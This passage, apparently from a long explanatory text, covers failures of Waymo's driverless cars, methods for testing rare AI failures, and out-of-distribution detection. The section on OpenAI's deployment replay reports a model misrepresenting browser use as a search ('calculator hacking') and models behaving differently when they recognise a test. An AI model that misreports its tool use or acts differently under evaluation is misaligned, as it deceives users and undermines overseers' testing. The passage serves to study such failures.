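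The missed signs in Phoenix look most like the result of missing training data, but Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the cars missed them. Poor placement of the signs, an outdated map or a weakness in the software could have the same effect. Waymo blamed a particular update for the school bus incidents, but it doesn't blame one here, and this recall covers software going back to March 2022.

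The seven Bay Area cars ran the same system and met much the same scene, so they made the same mistake on the same day. Seven human drivers with the same average skill would probably not all have driven between the cones. Shared software makes a correction easier to distribute, but it can also let one weakness cause several incidents within hours.

Waymo stopped its driverless freeway service, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow the cars down when they detected one. In October the cars began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision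 or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before Waymo can return, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo has since stopped its freeway rides in other states too, though it still tests there with trained specialists in the cars.

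The hand-signal recall came after a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember the last instruction until the officer reappeared. The car may not have done so, but the public description is too brief to tell. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

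### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, and Potter repeats these figures. When an Austin television station asked about the school buses, the company replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Even if Waymo's figures are exactly right, its cars could still be much worse than people at stopping for school buses.

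An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has 82% fewer, or 72. Over the same distance, each group meets 10,000 stopped school buses. The human drivers illegally pass 1% of them, or 100, and the driverless cars pass 5%, or 500. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.1 for the human drivers and 0.5 for the driverless cars. The fleet illegally passes school buses five times as often as the human drivers, but these violations account for only about 0.5 of its 72 injury crashes.

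The failure doesn't show up in the average for two reasons. Stopped school buses are a tiny share of what a car encounters, like the clinic patients with older cameras in the earlier example. Nearly every illegal pass also ends without a crash, so crash rates leave it out. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An injury statistic would include that collision but none of the passes that the Austin cameras recorded, although some of those passes may have involved worse driving.

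Koopman also questions how much can be learned about the current software from the accumulated miles. The school-bus fault supports this objection because, by Waymo's account, it appeared with a release that came after the first 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, the nine weeks in which that release was in wide use added only about 18 million, so an average over all the miles mostly describes versions without the fault. The earlier miles are still some evidence about the current software, because a new release probably keeps most of the old one's ability to avoid crashes. They are much weaker evidence about rare situations, because two releases can perform alike in ordinary driving and differ in unusual cases, just as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers could match on a standard test and differ elsewhere.

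Koopman also compares the cars with Austin's human drivers. By January, the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. It had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers in general, which Koopman puts at roughly 1 per 100 cars. The Waymo rate is about 12 times higher, but a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does. Two million miles a week, divided among 2,000 to 3,000 cars, comes to between 35,000 and 52,000 miles per car each year, about three to four times what a typical American car covers. Adjusting for this would reduce the gap to about three- or fourfold. That is a rough guess, because the two groups may drive at different hours and on different streets.

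Waymo stresses its cars' average safety over all driving, while Koopman, a critic, argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Taken strictly, Koopman's standard could keep a car that would prevent many deaths off the road because it handles one situation slightly worse than people do. But Koopman proposes only excluding stopped school buses from the operational design domain until Waymo can show that it has solved the problem. That would preserve most of the average safety benefit and remove some of the worst behaviour.

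Waymo has kept its taxis away from floods and freeways, but in Austin it refused the school district's request to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. A school bus can stop on almost any residential street, so avoiding all school buses would be harder than avoiding freeways. It would still be possible, since school districts publish their bus stops and timetables, and Koopman points out that Austin's district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

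### The missing count of encounters

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. With sensor logs or video, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the steps that led to it, as the NTSB did in Tempe. But they can't work out how often it happens without knowing how many times the cars faced the same situation. Nineteen violations in 200 encounters with stopped school buses would be a failure rate of 9.5%, while the same number in 20,000 encounters would be about 0.1%.

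NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The recall report that Waymo filed a week later gives the number of citations but not of encounters. Miles driven are a poor substitute, because a car can drive thousands of miles at night or during school holidays without meeting a school bus.

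The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Austin's cameras recorded violations that its bus drivers never reported, so a city without such cameras could have the same problem and no record of it. When the district began to search its footage, the search itself raised the count, regardless of how the cars were driving. A comparison between cities, or between the months before and after an update, is fair only if the cameras and the effort spent reviewing footage stay the same.

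Bus cameras could supply part of the missing denominator if someone also counted the vehicles that stopped correctly. Reviewers could then compare driverless cars with human drivers at the same buses, on the same streets and at the same times of day. The count would also make it easier to interpret a period without violations after an update. If the encounters were independent, 300 in a row without a violation would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%, compared with below about 10% for 30 in a row.

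## How edge cases are tested before release

Counting encounters with school buses can show how often driverless cars mishandle them, but only once the cars are on the road. Developers try to find such failures earlier by testing. They list the conditions in which people will use the system, look for combinations missing from their data, and collect or create examples of them. They then decide what counts as a pass, run the tests, and rerun each failed case on every later version.

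### Finding the gaps in the data

The developer of a pedestrian detector might list ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain, an unlit street and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. All ten together make 1,024 combinations, but taken two at a time they make only 180, because there are 45 pairs and each pair has four settings (night with rain, night without rain, and so on). Every scene contains 45 of these settings, so six well-chosen scenes can include all 180. Software engineers call this combinatorial testing, and they rely on it because interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software.

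Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the idea to datasets. They define the coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ conditions that appear in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. If 27 of the detector's 180 pairs never appear in its training images, its pairwise coverage is 153/180, or 85%, and the developer knows which 27 kinds of image to collect.

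Cody and colleagues examined whether missing pairs of factor values matter by training a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which of 25 groups of similar-looking images it belongs to. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of images whose pairs had all appeared in training, and 18% of images with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

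Images with missing pairs were harder for the network. But at 45 degrees it also got about half of the covered images wrong, compared with 1% of upright ones. None of the four factors recorded rotation directly. If one had, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered. When the researchers left out the grouping by appearance, the relationship between coverage and error disappeared. The experiment is a counterexample to critics' claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs, but it also suggests that coverage is useful only if somebody has listed the right factors.

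One example of each combination is rarely enough, because a model learns from repetition. In ordinary software, a fault usually appears whenever the combination that triggers it does. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study with NIST researchers, therefore measured how often each combination occurs. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Developers can use coverage counts to decide where to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

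### Testing one behaviour at a time

Testers often create the missing cases for language systems by writing templates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers write simple tests for each skill on a list, such as handling negation or names. One template for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing. Filling in the blanks produces many sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of which the system should label negative.

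Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment systems this way. The table gives the share of cases each system failed.

| What the system should do | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not call "The food is not poor" negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Not call "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Give the same answer after a change of place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
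| Not become more positive when a negative phrase is added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These products date from 2019 and 2020, so the numbers don't show how current ones perform, but the comparison with ordinary testing is still useful. BERT, a research model of the same period, was right on 91.5% of held-out sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the template sentences that ended in a negation. The held-out sentences probably contained other clues to the answer, which the templates lacked.

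The last two rows of the table are metamorphic tests, which check that related inputs get related answers and don't require anyone to know the correct answer to either input. A developer can take an unlabelled photograph in which the detector finds a pedestrian, darken it slightly, and check that the detector still finds the pedestrian. A system can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice, so developers need tests with known answers too. They must also decide how much an answer can change before it counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a changed answer as a failure only if the system's predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1.

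The list of skills seems to help testers more than the templates do. In a two-hour experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing looked for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system found many faults they hadn't known about, although they had tested the product extensively and customers were already using it.

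Other researchers have since written similar test suites for hate speech detection, translation and clinical text, and some now use language models to write the test cases, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025). A language model can produce far more variants than a person, but it may share blind spots with the system under test.

### Corrupted and simulated scenes

Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to record in quantity, so developers alter ordinary recordings to imitate them. For example, fog weakens the returns that a car's lidar, or laser scanner, receives from distant objects. One simple method of imitating this keeps each point at distance $d$ with probability $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the density of the fog. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 per metre, about 37% of the points remain at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Engineers can apply this to any clear-weather recording and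 check whether the car still detects the vehicles in it.

It is hard to tell from a test on recorded sensor data how a car would drive. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered camera images and lidar points in 72 ways, first on recordings and then on the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a 450-metre street. Some camera alterations that caused only small average errors on the recordings made the real car leave its lane or collide. Others changed the model's outputs substantially but had little visible effect on the driving.

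A likely reason is that a recording doesn't change when the software makes a mistake. If the software steers slightly too far left in one frame, the next recorded frame still comes from a well-driven car. On the road, the next frame would come from further left, and errors can build up. The camera system in this study was a small network driving on a single street, so the gap may be smaller for commercial systems, but the gap is still a good reason not to accept a score on altered recordings as evidence of safe driving.

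In a simulator, the scene can respond to what the AI system does. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes that its cars may never have encountered (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or place other vehicles and control their behaviour. They can also replay a real drive and make the car act differently, for instance to learn whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac.

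The announcement gives no figures on how well behaviour in these scenes predicts behaviour on real roads. The flood incident behind Waymo's May recall happened two months after the announcement. The simulated flood filled a suburban cul-de-sac and the real one lay across a faster road, so the incident doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong. But it does show that being able to simulate floods doesn't ensure that a car will respond correctly to every flood.

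### Automatic searches for failures

Engineers who use scenario-based testing judge a car by how it handles specific situations instead of by total mileage. To test how it responds when another car cuts in, they might try ten distances, ten differences in speed and both wet and dry roads, which makes 200 runs. The car might pass a run if it avoids a collision and doesn't brake hard enough to endanger the car behind. As engineers add conditions, the number of runs soon becomes unmanageable, and most of them are uneventful.

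Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, testing language models on school maths problems whose names and numbers they could vary. In one problem, Jamie juggles 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. That makes 24 blue golf balls, but a small version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS often got the answer wrong, in one attempt calculating 2/7 of 84 as 12. Across versions of this problem, about 82% of the model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

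To find such weak spots, the algorithm first gives every name and number an equal chance of being chosen. It runs a batch, records which values occur most often in the failures, and makes them more likely in the next batch. Because this oversamples failures, the algorithm corrects the final estimate with the same kind of importance weight that developers use for covariate shift. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. They also found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one template differed in failure rate by a factor of 2.4, a difference that an ordinary test would probably have missed.

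The resulting rates apply to problems whose values are all equally likely, not to the questions people ask. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method therefore works well for measuring a known weakness precisely, but is less useful when a test has produced almost no failures.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing, a method that searches for the most likely way a moving system could fail. In a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk, for example, a search algorithm could choose at each moment how the pedestrian moves and how much noise the sensors pick up. The simulator outputs the probability of those choices and whether a collision occurred. The algorithm improves by trial and error, earning the highest reward for collisions reached through probable choices.

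Testers need to consider how likely a collision is, because almost any car will hit a pedestrian who leaps in front of it without warning. Suppose one collision requires three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another requires a single event with a probability of 0.001. The first collision has a probability of 0.01, so it is ten times as likely as the second and more urgent to fix.

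Researchers used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a search using deep neural networks was more efficient than an older technique and found failures that were more likely to occur. Neither study establishes how many of the failures would have happened in use, since the searches took place in simulators.

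A search for likely failures also doesn't give a failure rate. Engineers can estimate one by importance sampling, if they know how common the dangerous situations are. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the test car crashes in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then one per million encounters, and 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters would probably contain no crash. If the simulator makes half of the encounters dangerous, 10,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Each one counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimate is

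$$\frac{50\times0.0002}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the engineers believed, this estimate is ten times too low. It also excludes any kind of crash that the simulator never produces.

Realistic danger can be difficult to simulate in traffic, because nearly all of a drive is uneventful and an algorithm learns little from the uneventful parts. Feng and colleagues (2023) addressed this with dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated road users only on the moments that affect safety. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the technique as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures in automated vehicles.

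### What a clean test result proves

A test without failures limits the failure rate but never shows that it is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

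Even if a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

The rule also helps a developer set a pass mark before the test. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of cyclists on snowy nights, the developer needs about 300 trials with such cyclists and no misses. If the developer allows one miss, the test needs about 470 trials. Setting the pass mark afterwards, or adding trials until the result looks good, invalidates the stated confidence.

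Targeted tests can put a limit on the rate of a rare failure with far fewer trials than random tests. Suppose cyclists on snowy nights make up 1 in 10,000 of a detector's cases. If the detector misses none of them in 300 targeted trials, then, with 95% confidence, such misses occur in at most about one in a million cases overall. Establishing the same limit by random sampling would take three million trials without such a miss.

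The limit of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent and represent the cases in question. If a tester fills each of 100 templates with 100 different names, the 10,000 sentences may amount to little more than 100 independent trials. The limit would then be closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

Testing pairs of conditions doesn't establish much about larger combinations. If a developer draws 1,200 scenes at random from ten yes-or-no conditions, each setting of two conditions appears about 300 times. If the detector passes all 300, its failure rate for that setting is probably below about 1%. Each full combination of ten appears only about once. If the detector fails only when four particular conditions coincide, about 75 scenes will expose the problem, but if it fails only when all ten coincide, there is a 31% chance that none will.

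A language model's results vary between runs, so testers may also need to repeat each prompt. If a prompt causes a failure 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running every prompt 59 times takes a lot of computation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a shallow first test and similarities between prompts to choose which prompts to repeat.

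The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

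The figure of 275 million miles assumes that the cars cause no deaths. If they do cause deaths, engineers have to estimate the rate instead, and they would need to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx 96$ deaths to know it within 20%. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent of the 275-million-mile test for injuries is only about 4 million miles. A fleet can therefore gather good evidence on injuries long before it has much on deaths.

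The report's conclusion that no developer could drive these distances before release still holds, but large fleets can now cover them in service. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. However, the argument depends on what Lorenzo Strigini calls "invariance in a system and the way it is used", in a post quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Koopman objected that Waymo's software updates weaken that assumption, and expanding to new cities weakens it too.

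### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models can face billions of prompts, far more than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. The method measures the probability that a model would fail on each prompt if run repeatedly, not only whether it failed. Some prompts are more likely than others to cause a failure, even when every recorded answer is acceptable.

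The researchers convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 scores above −1.5 and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.0. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.5 to the highest expected score. If that trend continues, 1 prompt in 100,000 will score above 0. The worst prompt in 100 would cause a failure about 1% of the time, the worst in 1,000 about 7%, and the worst in 100,000 about 37%. A test of 1,000 prompts would have given little direct warning of the 37% failure rate.

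Most of the experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Such requests are deliberate misuse, but the same calculation applies to any failure with a measurable probability. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

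The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so they can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

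Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare prompts if its behaviour on common ones carries little information about it. They therefore train the model itself so that its scores on common prompts predict its scores on rare ones. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where the model must never reveal a password and in a simple simulated world with traps. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't yet clear whether the method works on much larger ones.

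In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in steps. They start with random prompts, keep those that produced the worst outputs, generate variations of them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 20% of the final set cross the failure threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs.

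However, Eshra and colleagues' prompts are generated by a mathematical recipe, not written by users. They state that their results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a failure will occur in use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that some rare-event estimators collapse to zero and others are consistently too high or too low. They recommend choosing an estimator based on which kind of error would be more harmful.

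### Replaying real conversations

Few studies compare predictions made before a model's release with its later behaviour in use. The most direct comparison is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal details removed.

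Researchers compared replaying conversations with testing on a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about as often as guessing would.

Keeping every failure as a permanent test helps developers check that an old fault hasn't returned, and the Microsoft sentiment team used such tests this way. But these tests over-represent the situations in which earlier versions failed, and a new version may fail in others. To estimate the overall failure rate, a developer also needs a fresh, representative sample.

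OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compares replay with the assumption that each behaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model. Replay gave a better estimate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better overall. It did better mainly where rates had changed substantially (8 of 11), which is when a developer most needs a warning. The median error across releases was a factor of 1.5.

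The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked (distribution shift) were therefore a smaller problem than the unrealistic test environment, at least between closely related models a few months apart.

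Replay also has an advantage over written tests because models are less likely to recognise it as a test, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all conventional tests as tests, but it classified only 5.1% of replayed conversations that way, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that much error can still separate common failures from rare ones, though other aspects of use, such as how often people ask a model to use tools, may have changed more since then.

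### Failures that nobody thought to test

The main objection to this testing is that people can only test for situations they imagine. The Uber system in the Tempe crash did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If its testers had also left such pedestrians out of their scenarios, the tests would not have exposed the omission, no matter how many the system passed.

Search methods can find combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but only among the things the simulator or template can vary. A search that controls a pedestrian's speed and direction will never reveal that the car misreads a hand signal. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones because it tested the wrong conditions.

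Tests that use real data can cover situations their designers didn't think of. In a retrospective check, OpenAI's automated audit of replayed conversations would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, even though no existing test covered that behaviour. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one, fairly common fault. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses targeted tests for rare, severe ones. Old conversations also can't include uses that only become possible with the new model.

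A staged release extends testing to new uses while limiting the number of people at risk. If a system that would handle a million uses a day is first released to 1% of its users, it handles about 10,000. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would then appear about once a day instead of 100 times. Three days without a failure would suggest a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000, provided that the early users resemble the later ones and that someone notices every failure. In Austin, nobody reported the illegal passing of school buses until the school district searched its footage.

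Staged release still exposes people to faults that the developer hasn't found, which is easier to justify when the result is a wrong restaurant recommendation than when it is a crash. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that nobody may be able to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a trained driver in the car, or by excluding situations where the evidence of safety is weakest, such as freeways or floods, and adding them one at a time as results come in.

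## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Even after careful testing and a staged release, a system will receive inputs that its developer never tried. If it can recognise them as unfamiliar, it can decline to answer, stop or ask a person. The obvious signal, the model's own confidence, is unreliable because a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

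### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A neural network classifier's probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes it knows, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that knows only cats and dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane contains a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently choose one of them. The exponential function used to compute the probabilities also turns modest differences between scores into near certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%.

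Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs gets worse with distance from the training data. ReLU is a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It makes a network divide the space of inputs into regions, within which the class scores change linearly. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others almost always grows, so the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit.

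### Scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest softmax probability, a measure of its confidence, is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. That was still usually lower than its confidence on real digits, so the score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The detector worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs were more like the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting words from tweets and 0.61 for words from blogs.

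A second approach measures distance in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers $f(x)$ that a network computes just before its class scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and score a new input by its distance from the nearest one:

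$$\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training examples vary around their class averages, so an input's distance from an average counts for more in directions where the examples vary little. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, this method detected 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for an earlier method based on confidence.

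A distance score can help detect an unfamiliar input only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar representations, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance.

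A third approach trains several copies of a model from different random starting points and checks whether they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced such groups of networks to estimate uncertainty. If two copies each give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, they agree that it is ambiguous. If one gives cat a 100% chance and the other gives dog a 100% chance, their average is also 50/50, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. However, the copies can learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also point out that plausible models become more alike as familiar data accumulate, so they disagree less even though unfamiliar inputs are just as common as before.

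### Choosing a threshold

All these methods produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the unfamiliar inputs score 1.4 standard deviations higher on average. A detector with these scores has an AUROC of 0.84.

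| Familiar inputs flagged | False alarms per day | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Unfamiliar inputs missed | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 18 | 82 | 15% |
| 5% | 495 | 40 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 71 | 29 | 3.5% |

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but produces many more false alarms. Because familiar inputs are 99 times as common, most alarms are false unless the threshold is so high that it misses nearly all the unfamiliar inputs. The middle row is close to real results. Li and colleagues found that, across 14 image models, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

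### Benchmark results and a theoretical limit

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network. All the versions had the same design and were trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. No detector was best for every version. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard version's tended to make detection slightly worse. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the exact model it will monitor, and again after retraining.

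The same experiments show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. The softmax score separated the networks' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.50 on that task, no better than chance. But GRAM was much better than the softmax score at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified (0.90 versus 0.68). A hospital that mainly wants to catch wrong diagnoses might reasonably prefer the softmax score.

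Larger models improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues built an "oracle" detector that learned from labelled examples of the very images it had to find, which a real developer would not have. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the hardest test was below 0.95. Detection can also fail almost completely on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) is a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials. Across its 264 settings, every detector that had no labelled examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

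Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, where learning means approaching the best possible detector as the data grow. One obstacle is overlap, when the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. It is better to accept such inputs if unfamiliar ones are rare and to reject them if unfamiliar ones are common. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so an algorithm can't learn from the data which to do.

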